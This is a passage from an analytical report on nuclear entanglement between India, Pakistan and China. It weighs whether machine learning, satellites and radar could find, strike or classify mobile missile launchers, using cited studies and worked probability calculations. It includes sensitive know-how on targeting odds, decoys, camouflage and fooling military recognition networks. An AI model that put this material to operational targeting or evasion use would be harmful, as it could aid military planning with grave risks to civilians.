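The ranking below gives most weight to whether the same aircraft, launchers or facilities serve both nuclear and conventional missions, then to how soon a conventional campaign would be likely to attack them and how strong the evidence for a nuclear role is. The order is a judgement. BrahMos would move to the top of its list if good evidence of a nuclear version appeared, and the DF-26 would be less worrying if China were known to keep its nuclear launchers in separate brigades.

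| Pair and rank | System | Reason for its place | Evidence of a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan 1 | Pakistani Mirages and their bases | Both missions at two known bases, which are early targets in an air war | Fairly strong |
| India–Pakistan 2 | Nasr, Ghaznavi, Babur and Shaheen-I | Near the border, with ranges similar to those of conventional Fatah missiles | Strong for the missiles, weak for individual launchers |
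| India–Pakistan 3 | Indian Mirage 2000Hs and Jaguars | Ordinary strike aircraft, some with a nuclear role | Fairly strong |
| India–Pakistan 4 | Prithvi-II and Agni-I | Short range, and possibly dual-capable | Strong for the missiles, unclear for any conventional role |
| India–Pakistan 5 | BrahMos | India uses it in conventional strikes, and a Pakistani adviser calls it dual-capable | Disputed |
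| China–India 1 | DF-26 | One launcher for both warheads, with about a third in a nuclear role | Strong for the total, weak for individual brigades |
| China–India 2 | Rocket Force regional headquarters and supply units | Supervise or supply nuclear brigades and probably conventional ones | Strong for the nuclear role, partly inferred for the sharing |
| China–India 3 | Indian Mirage 2000Hs and Jaguars | The same aircraft could fight on either front | Fairly strong |
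| China–India 4 | H-6N bombers | Nuclear-capable members of a conventional bomber family | Moderate |

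## Judging whether mobile launchers can be found and hit in time

A Shaheen-II or a DF-26 counts as an entangled system because of what it can carry. To threaten one, an opponent has to detect its launcher, track it, deliver a weapon to the right spot and destroy it before the crew drives away or fires. If each of the four steps works 95 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Published tests of machine learning mostly cover detection.

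### Reading a detection test

Developers train a detection model on images with and without the object, then test it on new images. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real. A model that flagged every truck in a province would have perfect recall and almost no precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. For a search over a large area, an analyst also needs the number of false detections per thousand square kilometres, which determines how much checking people must do.

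*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) gives enough detail to work out all of these. The University of Missouri team had only 94 Chinese air-defence sites to train on. They flipped, rotated and shifted the images and added greyscale copies to produce almost 900,000 training images, then made about 3.6 million more from nearby ground with no missile site. Their best network averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy on test images.

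Such a score is a poor guide to a real search, where nearly all the ground is empty. At the strict threshold the team chose, the network wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the empty test images. The software divided the search area, 88,643 square kilometres of south-eastern China, into 19.7 million overlapping squares. At the same error rate, the search would have produced about 315,000 false alarms. The network flagged only 9,278 squares, which a second program grouped into 2,079 candidate sites. The candidates included 15 of the 16 real sites in the area. Before anyone checked the list, recall was 94 per cent and precision 0.7 per cent, with about 23 false candidates per thousand square kilometres.

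Four novices then reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes. They rejected nearly all the false ones and reached an average F1 score of 90 per cent, though one novice missed five of the 16 sites. Three students with more experience of satellite images searched the same area by eye and got the same average score, but needed about 57 hours. These times exclude the roughly 13 hours that the network ran. The novices never saw one of the sites because the grouping program had discarded it. The network had detected that site with 99.999 per cent confidence, but the program treated a lone detection as noise.

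Models and processors have improved greatly since 2017, so a search that took 13 hours then would now take much less time. But an air-defence site is much easier to find than a mobile launcher. It has a ring of launch pads up to 250 metres across and stays in place for years, so the team could search stored images regardless of their age. The launchers at these sites were often absent. Marcum and colleagues note that crews routinely move them between sites or hide them in nearby buildings, so an empty site may still be in use. The same technique would suit a search for missile garrisons, tunnel entrances and prepared launch positions. It would give an attacker a list of places to watch, but not the position of a launcher on a given night.

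Figures for vehicles are less encouraging, or harder to interpret. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the US military's AI system for finding and managing targets, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The current version of Maven is probably better. A single accuracy figure, like the 94 per cent that the Indian Army has claimed for its own tools, leaves out the number of false detections.

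Radar images raise a similar problem. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a collection of airborne radar images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and similar targets. Marcum and colleagues cite one method that classified 96 per cent of them correctly. Sorting known vehicles into types is easier than finding one vehicle in a province full of other metal objects. A vehicle's radar image also changes with the viewing angle and any covering the crew has added.

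### What the sensors can cover

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 per cent of the time, and less in some places and seasons. They also checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours. An attacker could therefore rarely locate an entire scattered force at once with cameras.

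Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a sharp image of the ground. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight frequency shift their motion causes in the echo. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a much larger shift, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected cars travelling at only 8 km/h. When a launcher parks, it disappears from the moving-target data, and the attacker has to find it again in an image. Aircraft and drones can carry both kinds of radar much closer to the target, but they cannot fly over an adversary's territory in peacetime, and air defences can shoot them down in war.

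Continuous radar coverage from space once looked impossibly expensive. In 2007, the most capable design examined by the US Congressional Budget Office had 21 satellites. They would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each one covers about a hundredth as much ground as one of the budget office's satellites. Judged by ground coverage alone, about 2,100 small satellites would match the 21 large ones, for roughly $10–20 billion before launch costs.

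In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated using radar satellites to track launchers during an attack. In the simulations, this required at least 50 satellites and a total budget of a few hundred billion dollars. Cheaper satellites could overturn the cost estimate. They would do less to weaken MacDonald's other finding, that the countermeasures are cheap or already available, because each added radar would be as easy to deceive as the first.

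A launcher crew that uses its radio may also reveal its position, because several satellites receiving the same transmission can locate its source. Crews can reduce this risk by using very short transmissions, buried cables or laser links. According to the Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea’s Missile Program and What Comes Next*, satellites usually track road-mobile missiles by looking for a known pattern of vehicles travelling in convoy. Solid-fuel missiles probably need fewer vehicles because they travel with their fuel already inside. Pakistan's solid-fuel Nasr and Shaheen missiles are therefore probably harder to find this way than its liquid-fuelled Ghauri.

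### Commercial tracking in the Iran war

During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, Chinese companies advertised that AI and open data could expose American forces. An April 2026 Philadelphia Inquirer article, *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, describes two of these companies, both based in Hangzhou. MizarVision published images and counts of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and tracked two American carrier groups towards the Middle East. Jing'an Technology claimed to have located more than 100 US warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements by cross-checking ship and flight data. It also released what it said was a recording of two B-2 stealth bombers communicating, but later deleted it.

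Neither company gives a precision or recall figure for its claims. Their targets were also unusually easy to find. Aircraft carriers are enormous, air bases do not move, and many ships and aircraft broadcast their positions to avoid collisions. A mobile nuclear missile launcher is much smaller than a carrier, can move, and does not broadcast its position. US officials doubt that the firms can penetrate stealth communications. Some analysts think the firms exaggerate, and point out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, surprised Beijing even though MizarVision claims to have followed the build-up for months.

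Tracking air bases still matters for entangled forces, because frequent commercial images could show when Pakistan's nuclear-capable Mirages leave Masroor and Rafiqui. The companies also give their government a way to help a partner unofficially. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a state can benefit from such firms and disclaim responsibility for what they do. In a war between India and Pakistan, India might suspect that Pakistan had received useful images from China but be unable to prove it.

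### The area a launcher can reach

Suppose a sensor detects a launcher, which then drives away at 40 km/h, and a weapon arrives 30 minutes later. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of the sighting, an area of about 1,257 square kilometres (π × 20²). The area grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts it to a quarter. The table gives illustrative figures for the same speed. Its two satellite intervals come from Fetter and Sankaran, who report that Planet's 21 SkySat satellites pass over a given place six times a day on average and that the company plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day.

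| Delay since last sighting | Example of what causes it | Distance (km) | Area (sq km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | A missile flying 300 km at 3,000 km/h | 4 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | The flight of an intercontinental missile | 20 | 1,257 |
| 48 minutes | The gap between satellites at 30 passes a day | 32 | 3,217 |
| 4 hours | The gap between satellites at six passes a day | 160 | 80,425 |

If analysts and commanders need 20 minutes to confirm a sighting and approve a strike, a missile with a six-minute flight arrives 26 minutes after the sighting, when the launcher could be anywhere in an area of 944 square kilometres. If software cuts those 20 minutes to two, the area shrinks to 89 square kilometres. Between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, faster analysis could therefore matter more than sharper images, because the missile's flight is a small part of the total delay. At intercontinental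 range, the flight alone takes 20 to 40 minutes, and software cannot shorten it.

The weapon determines how much of the remaining uncertainty the attacker can tolerate. Suppose a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. Covering the 1,257 square kilometres where the launcher could be would take at least 45 warheads based on area alone, and more than 50 because the circles must overlap to leave no gaps. If the launcher can use only one road, it must be somewhere along a 40-kilometre stretch, which seven warheads would cover. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads per launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can use many roads or leave them.

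Terrain can also help the attacker. A heavy launcher needs firm ground and strong bridges, and before a war begins, software can map the places it could reach. Mountain roads might halve its speed, which would cut the search area to 314 square kilometres. But ordinary trucks must use the same few roads, so the attacker would have to search a smaller area with more traffic.

By the same calculation, covering the whole area with conventional warheads would take 40,000 of them if each destroys a launcher within 100 metres. A state using conventional weapons therefore has to know where each launcher is almost until impact. A drone overhead can provide updates if it survives, and an aircraft or a guided missile can use them. Fetter and Sankaran explain that American nuclear missiles cannot use such updates because the United States, fearing that an enemy would interfere with the link, has not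 equipped them to receive information after launch. They add that the warheads on American ballistic missiles cannot manoeuvre once they separate, about ten minutes into flight.

Conventional forces that cannot disarm the other side can still destroy individual launchers by chance, when a drone passes over one that has stopped or is leaving its garrison. A few such losses could frighten a government.

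Mobile launchers are most vulnerable in their garrisons, where India, Pakistan and China keep most of theirs in peacetime. Satellites photograph these sites regularly. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state able to detect preparations to disperse might see a brief opportunity to strike before the launchers leave. A mobile force is therefore easiest to destroy at the start of a crisis, which gives its owner a reason to move it early.

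### Decoys, tunnels and jamming

The side hiding its launchers can also respond by deploying decoys, covering real launchers with nets or radar-absorbing material, and jamming the radars overhead. Suppose a state with 30 launchers adds nine decoys for each, giving its enemy 300 targets it cannot tell apart. If the enemy has 150 weapons, each 90 per cent effective, it should expect 16 or 17 of the real launchers to survive.

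A state can also disguise real launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher would look like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even the sharpest satellite images would not have been enough to distinguish it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. The National Interest's *North Korea's New ICBMs* cites reporting by journalists Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder that Pakistan similarly moves nuclear weapons in unarmoured civilian vehicles on ordinary roads. This makes the weapons harder to track but less protected against theft or accidents.

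Generative AI can also help a state hide its launchers. It could produce fake radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from real messages, and the state could set up hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for every genuine one. The attacker's recognition software is also vulnerable. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how an opponent can alter an object so that a neural network misidentifies it with high confidence, or corrupt the data from which the network learns. Developers can train a network to resist tricks they know about, but a state may keep its best tricks out of peacetime exercises, leaving the attacker no examples to train on until the war has started.

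Tunnels hide launchers from both cameras and radar. In 2018, commercial images revealed Sakkanmol, an undisclosed North Korean missile base with deep tunnels for the missiles, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018). Images from above could not show how many launchers were inside. But tunnel entrances are fixed, so an attacker could block them and trap a launcher it had never located. A state that relies on tunnels needs several exits, or has to move its launchers out before an attack.

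Good operating practices help mobile launchers survive, even without special equipment. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that the literature on vulnerable launchers implicitly assumes poor practices, and that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep today's launchers survivable. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well Pakistani and Indian crews follow such practices, and an army could stop following them under the pressure of war.

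### Destroying every launcher

To disarm an opponent, an attacker must destroy every launcher, or leave no more than it is willing to see fired. If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 30 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about 4 per cent (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). At 98 per cent per launcher, it is about 55 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to other forces. The largest has 126 launchers, the sum of Kristensen and Korda's estimates for Pakistan's land-based missiles.

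| Launchers | 90% chance for each | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 55% | 74% |
| 126 | below 0.1% | 0.2% | 8% | 28% |

Small forces are much more vulnerable, but even a force of ten gives the attacker poor odds unless nearly every strike succeeds. An Indian planner concerned only with protecting distant cities could leave Pakistan's short-range Nasr and Abdali missiles out of the count, but would have to add its 36 nuclear-capable aircraft.

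It is unrealistic to assume that the chances of destroying each launcher are independent, because the launchers share weaknesses and the attacker uses the same systems against all of them. If the attacker's software mistakes a new kind of decoy for a launcher, it will do so everywhere. If the attacker has broken the code that the defender uses for dispersal orders, it may find every unit at once. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker's surveillance works as planned, giving a 98 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and a 20 per cent chance that the defender has defeated it, which lowers this to 58 per cent. The average is still 90 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 30 launchers is about 44 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under independence. If the defender has defeated the surveillance, the attacker can expect about 13 launchers to survive instead of three.

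Correlation therefore makes both complete success and disastrous failure more likely. A cautious leader would focus on the 13 survivors, but one who already believed that nuclear war was coming might focus on the 44 per cent. Neither leader could verify the figures in advance, because they depend on whether the enemy has a secret countermeasure.

An attacker with missile defences does not need to destroy every launcher on the ground. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defences stop 70 per cent of them, the chance that no missile gets through rises from 4 to about 40 per cent. India is developing missile defences, and its S-400 batteries can engage some ballistic missiles. Pakistani planners may therefore see India's surveillance and its defences as parts of the same threat, even if India acquired each for other reasons.

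### Submarines

A ballistic missile submarine avoids most of these problems, because radar and cameras cannot detect objects far below the surface. Fetter and Sankaran doubt other writers' suggestion that radar satellites could detect the waves a submarine makes at the surface. They write that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of only 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect with its most detailed setting, but only if its operators already knew where to point it. At five knots and a depth of 100 metres, a submarine leaves no detectable waves, and in one day at that speed it could be anywhere in roughly 155,000 square kilometres of sea.

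An enemy can also find a submarine by waiting outside its port and following it as it leaves. For parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea. Uncrewed vessels could make trailing cheaper. India may at times have only one armed submarine on patrol, so an enemy that trailed it would have found India's entire force at sea. A submarine armed with K-15 missiles, which have a range of 700 kilometres, must also stay fairly close to its targets, so an enemy has less area to search. Pakistan has no nuclear missiles at sea yet and depends entirely on its land-based launchers and aircraft.

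### Strike tempo in the 2026 Iran war

The war on Iran is the best recent evidence of how fast an AI-assisted campaign can move. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, supplied by the American company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. In earlier campaigns, staff compiled and checked target lists by hand. An attacker that can process targets this fast spends less time between sighting and strike, which is the delay that matters most at short range.

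But this figure counts targets struck, while the success of a disarming attack depends on how many weapons survive. The figure does not separate buildings from vehicles or moving vehicles from parked ones, or show that the targets were correct. The campaign included a strike on a school at Minab that press reports blame partly on outdated intelligence. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers could return the next day for anything they had missed. A nuclear-armed state might fire from a launcher that was missed within the next hour. Even at the pace Newsweek reported, striking 126 launchers would take three hours, far longer than Pakistan's warning time or missile flight times.

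### The argument over secure second strikes

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, the best-known proponents of the view that technology is making nuclear forces vulnerable, summarise it in the Belfer Center's 2017 policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or building many. Lieber and Press calculate that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo has risen from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent now. They believe better sensors are making hiding less effective, as better accuracy has done with hardening. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster.

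The evidence for vulnerability to attack is stronger for silos than for mobile launchers. A silo's position is known, so better accuracy directly improves the chance of destroying it. Lieber and Press themselves call finding mobile forces a major challenge, and accept that states can still deploy nuclear weapons that can survive an attack. They expect the strongest countries to manage this and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that new technology is making states more able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

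Glaser's *The end of MAD?* (2025) introduces studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command and control, and missile defence that reach the opposite conclusion about the major powers. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Glaser concludes that American prospects for limiting damage in a nuclear war are "poor and declining". Fetter and Sankaran, who wrote one of the studies, are a little more guarded. They think a capable state should be able to defeat persistent surveillance with camouflage and deception, but doubt whether governments will trust those measures enough to forgo a nuclear build-up.

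The disagreement is partly about method. Lieber and Press emphasise improvements in sensors and weapons, while Glaser's contributors and MacDonald give more weight to how the other side can respond. The sceptics have the better case on mobile launchers, because an attack has to succeed at every step against nearly every launcher, while the defender needs only one countermeasure that works. Their case is strongest for large, well-run forces in large countries. If the United States has poor prospects against China, India's are far worse, because it has fewer satellites and weapons to cover the same distances.

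India's position against Pakistan is less hopeless, because Pakistan is smaller and much closer and India's surveillance has improved greatly. In 2003 India's best satellite images had a resolution of about six metres, too coarse to locate a vehicle. By 2018 it had at least six satellites that could resolve objects of a metre or less, two radar satellites, and Israeli-made drones with a range of 1,000 kilometres. Clary and Narang (2019) nevertheless judged that India was far from being able to carry out counterforce strikes on Pakistan's nuclear weapons. They thought even pursuing the ability was dangerous, because it would drive an arms race and give both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis.

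India has not dropped its no-first-use pledge or announced a counterforce strategy. The case for one comes from retired officials. Lieutenant General B.S. Nagal, a former head of the Strategic Forces Command, wrote in 2019 that first use would require surveillance able to find, track and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night, in all weather. India's two radar satellites could not come close to that. It has launched more since, but to meet Nagal's standard it would need continuous coverage of all of Pakistan and drones that could survive there. India also has reasons other than disarming Pakistan to buy satellites and accurate missiles, including its rivalry with China and the needs of a conventional war.

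More capable AI could change these judgements. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a state with a large lead in AI might be able to undermine another's nuclear forces. An interview by Rodriguez describes three ways to do this: locating all the weapons, disabling the command networks that would order retaliation, or intercepting whatever the other side fires. AI might combine weak clues from many sensors and connect sightings that human analysts would treat as unrelated, but it could not shorten a missile's flight, see through rock or make a camera work through cloud. Disabling command networks is perhaps the greater worry, because a cyberattack could succeed without locating any launchers.

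### Real and feared vulnerability

Horowitz and colleagues think automation is more likely to be seen as enabling counterforce attacks than to actually enable them. The survival table helps explain why perception and reality can differ. With a force of 30 launchers, retaliation is nearly certain if the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, but at 98 per cent the attacker would destroy them all more often than not. The government that owns the launchers cannot measure that chance. It can count the enemy's satellites and drones, watch how well the enemy hunts conventional launchers in a war, and listen to the enemy's boasts. Colonel Vinayak Bhat, a retired Indian imagery analyst, wrote in 2017 that "nothing can be hidden from satellite imagery". A Pakistani officer may know that this is untrue and still not be sure that India's leaders know it.

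An analyst should therefore estimate two things for each pair of states: the attacker's real ability and what the defender is likely to believe about it. China's launchers are safe from India by both estimates, because China has many of them in a very large country and its planners measure their force mainly against American surveillance. India's land-based missile force is small and faces a stronger opponent in China, which has launched more than 400 satellites in two years, according to Fetter and Sankaran. China would still have to find the launchers across a large country, and it has pledged no first use, but Indian planners may give that pledge less weight than the satellites.

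The two estimates differ most for Pakistan. Its force of well over 100 launchers would very probably survive an Indian attempt to destroy it, especially after dispersal. But Pakistan has little territory to hide them in and no nuclear-armed submarines to fall back on, and India's surveillance is improving every year. If Pakistan lost several launchers in the first days of a war, its leaders would have to decide whether India had been lucky or had learned how to find the rest.

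## Judging whether nuclear and conventional launchers can be told apart

An attacker that can find and hit a mobile launcher may still want to spare it if it is nuclear. Sensors can detect a launcher by measuring features such as the vehicle's length or the radar echo from its metal body, but telling whether it is nuclear often depends on something that no satellite or drone can see.

### Why discrimination is harder than detection

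A nuclear warhead sits inside the missile, and many missiles sit inside a sealed canister. Acton adds that warheads are small and easy to move discreetly, so overhead images rarely show whether one is present. In peacetime, China, Russia and the United States appear never to load nuclear warheads on their dual-capable weapons. An analyst who calls a launcher "nuclear" may therefore mean that its missile type has a nuclear version, that its unit has a nuclear mission, or that a warhead is on board now. Image recognition mainly helps identify the missile type.

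China's DF-21 is a favourable case because its nuclear and conventional versions look different. The nuclear DF-21A travels on an articulated lorry in a flat-topped canister, while the conventional DF-21D has a one-piece vehicle and a canister with a long nose. Acton judged that American analysts should have little difficulty telling them apart in satellite images if their surveillance was working normally and China was not trying to deceive them. A vision model could presumably learn the same difference. But the DF-26 has since taken over the DF-21's nuclear role, and its crews can fit a nuclear or a conventional warhead to the same missile, so a correct label could quickly become wrong without any change in the vehicle's appearance.

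Sometimes images do not show the features that distinguish a nuclear system from a conventional one. In 1978, American surveillance flights photographed Soviet-made MiG-23s in Cuba, but analysts could not tell whether they were a conventional export model or a version with a nuclear role. Better software would not have helped, because the differences lay in engine parts and weapon fittings that were invisible from above. The uncertainty lasted until February 1979, when Cuba published clear photographs in its armed forces' magazine.

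Another obstacle is the shortage of labeled examples for training a classifier. Confirmation that a particular launcher was nuclear has to come from a source such as an intercepted order or a spy, and the software will learn any mistakes in the labels. Developers cannot easily make up for the shortage with civilian pictures. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) reports that models trained on such pictures may perform poorly on military vehicles. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) reports that close similarity between versions of the same vehicle also makes recognition harder in radar images.

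A classifier trained on few examples may learn to rely on the background instead of the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network given whole images identified 90.8 per cent correctly. A network given only the ground, with the vehicle blanked out, still identified 63.3 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. Shaya then trained networks on images from two simple settings and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy was 22.8 per cent on whole images and 30.8 per cent on images showing only the vehicle, so the background had become misleading. Using a model that other researchers had trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem.

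Most pictures of a nuclear brigade's launchers probably show them at or near their garrison. A classifier could score well in peacetime tests by recognising the garrison, and then fail when the launchers disperse.

Gaps in the training data can also push errors in one direction. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types from the viewing angle used in the test, but on images of ten others only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those ten correctly 9 per cent of the time and assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to one of the other 30 types. An intelligence service probably has many pictures of conventional launchers in the field, because armies use them in wars, and few of nuclear ones. If Shaya's result also holds for missile launchers, software would tend to label a dispersed nuclear launcher as conventional, which is the error a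 careful attacker most needs to avoid.

### Indirect clues and how they fail

Because they cannot see the warhead, analysts look for signs around it. Acton discusses most of the clues below.

| Clue | What it may suggest | Why it may fail in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and escorts | Extra security may mean that a warhead is present | Valuable conventional missiles may have guards too, and nuclear units may drop their escorts to avoid attention |
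| Home garrison | A launcher has the same role as its brigade | Launchers leave their garrisons and mix with others, and some brigades may have both roles |
| Storage sites | A launcher that loads at a nuclear depot probably has a nuclear warhead | Warheads may leave the depot early, or crews may fit them underground |
| Communications | Nuclear units may use special equipment and procedures | Units may stop transmitting, or conventional units may carry the same equipment |
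| Support vehicles | A meeting with a warhead transporter suggests a nuclear load | The vehicles may meet under cover or when no sensor is overhead |
| Movement patterns | Past exercises show how a unit usually moves | A unit trying to survive may abandon its routine |

Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, shows several of these signs. Russia bases dual-capable aircraft and missiles there, and has renovated a storage site with partly buried bunkers and triple fencing. Officials from NATO countries have said since the early 2000s that Russia keeps nuclear weapons in the territory. Acton points out that these officials often don't make clear whether they mean warheads or only the systems that could carry them. Russia may have renovated the bunkers only so that it could bring warheads in quickly during a crisis.

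A garrison's known role is a good guide to whether its launchers are nuclear or conventional only while they stay near it. Acton takes 200 kilometres as a plausible dispersal distance, because a 1991 treaty confined Soviet mobile intercontinental missiles to areas of roughly that radius. At that distance, nuclear and conventional versions of the same missile could intermingle if their garrisons were less than 400 kilometres apart. In 2020 Acton found only one pair of Chinese brigades that might be close enough. However, a leaked Chinese military textbook from 2004 describes moving conventional missiles between theatres during a war, which could allow many more to intermingle. Pakistan's territory is small enough for its missile units to intermingle without travelling far.

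Acton thinks the most reliable method would be to follow each launcher continuously from the moment its crew loads a warhead. Suppose, for illustration, that one sensor hands a launcher over to another 12 times a day, and that each handover keeps track of the right vehicle 98 per cent of the time. The chance of still following the right launcher at the end of the day is 78 per cent (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78). If two launchers enter a tunnel and only one comes out, the attacker no longer knows which one it is watching.

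India has a system that can draw on such clues. It combines live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of records on Pakistani units' radio emissions, equipment and movements, according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, a US think tank. Machine learning may find habits in these records that an analyst would miss. But Pakistan's Army Rocket Force Command was created only in August 2025, so older records contain little about how its units behave. The magazine also warns that rocket, artillery and missile systems can have similar signatures.

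### Ambiguity before launch

Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* argues that uncertainty about whether a warhead is nuclear is probably more dangerous before launch than after it. Once a missile is in flight, leaders have only minutes and few choices. Before launch, the uncertainty can last for weeks, giving leaders time to issue threats, disperse their own forces or attack the launcher. These steps are less extreme than a nuclear response, so leaders are more likely to take them. Mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one also does most of its harm before launch, because after launch the detonation will soon reveal the mistake.

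In 1962, the Soviet Union sent Cuba two types of coastal-defence missile with nearly identical airframes, one conventional and one nuclear. American analysts correctly identified the conventional type at four sites, then wrongly assumed that the nuclear missiles, which were still in crates, were also conventional. Acton calls this extrapolation, and thinks it is often unavoidable because intelligence is incomplete. Analysts may then hold on to the mistake, because people tend to interpret new evidence as support for what they already believe and give too much weight to their first estimate.

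Political leaders are more likely to make the opposite mistake. US intelligence never detected a nuclear warhead in Cuba during the crisis, yet Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the United States had to assume the MiG-21 fighters there were nuclear-armed. President Kennedy correctly doubted that they were. Acton concludes that when analysts cannot decide, leaders tend to treat an ambiguous weapon as nuclear, partly because underestimating it seems worse than overestimating it.

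Mistaking conventional launchers for nuclear ones can also escalate a war. Brown, in *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, reports Acton's example of a conflict in which China deploys conventional DF-26s and American analysts take them for nuclear ones. Washington would then wrongly think China had escalated.

Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. Some experiments suggest that people particularly dislike ambiguity, which psychologists distinguish from risk because the odds are unknown. Acton therefore thinks American leaders might be less willing to attack Chinese missiles of unknown type than missiles with an estimated probability of being conventional. A classifier supplies such an estimate, which could remove the leaders' hesitation even if it were based on poor data.

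Acton saw limited surveillance in South Asia as a partial safeguard, because a state cannot misidentify a launcher it never detects. If machine learning improves detection faster than classification, India and Pakistan will detect more launchers that they cannot identify as nuclear or conventional.

### Deliberate deception

A state can deliberately make its nuclear and conventional launchers harder to tell apart. It can protect conventional missiles by giving them the guards or communications equipment that usually accompany nuclear ones, or hide nuclear missiles by making them look conventional. Acton adds that the state can make misleading public statements or send private messages that it wants the enemy to intercept.

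Pakistan may already be doing something similar. Its military has said that the short-range Abdali missile can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, but Acton cites a former officer of the Strategic Plans Division who suggests that the missile is purely conventional and that Pakistan is deliberately encouraging uncertainty about it. If so, an Indian classifier trained on Pakistan's public statements would mislabel Abdali as dual-capable.

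Ordinary camouflage also makes vehicles harder to identify, even when they are in plain view. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, most of them taken close up and at ground level. On a 100-point measure of how well it identified and located the vehicles, the detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles but only 56.8 on those with foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. The vehicles usually remained visible, so the main difficulty was distinguishing similar models, as it would be with missile launchers.

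The team then used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to its training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. An attacker could use the same method to prepare for disguises it has seldom seen, but only if the generator can depict them realistically. The generator produced convincing foliage and netting, but its multi-spectral camouflage was less realistic and lowered the score on that type from 75.4 to 70.9. After the team refined the generator with 14 real examples, that score reached 79.8 at best.

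Generative AI may also let a state create false sightings without building decoys. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes how a state could use it to produce pictures of military equipment, or perhaps to insert artificial satellite images among those an opponent receives. A state that relies on commercial images would probably be more exposed than one with its own satellites.

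Deception can also backfire. If China dispersed nuclear and conventional launchers together to confuse American analysts, some nuclear missiles would leave their garrisons earlier than they otherwise would. Acton warns that Washington could take this as a sign that China was seriously considering nuclear use.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

An attacker can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to trust a classifier's label, by combining the share of launchers that are nuclear with the classifier's error rates. Suppose that one launcher in five is nuclear and that the classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of each kind. Every 100 launchers would give these results on average:

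| Actual type | Labelled nuclear | Labelled conventional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Conventional | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

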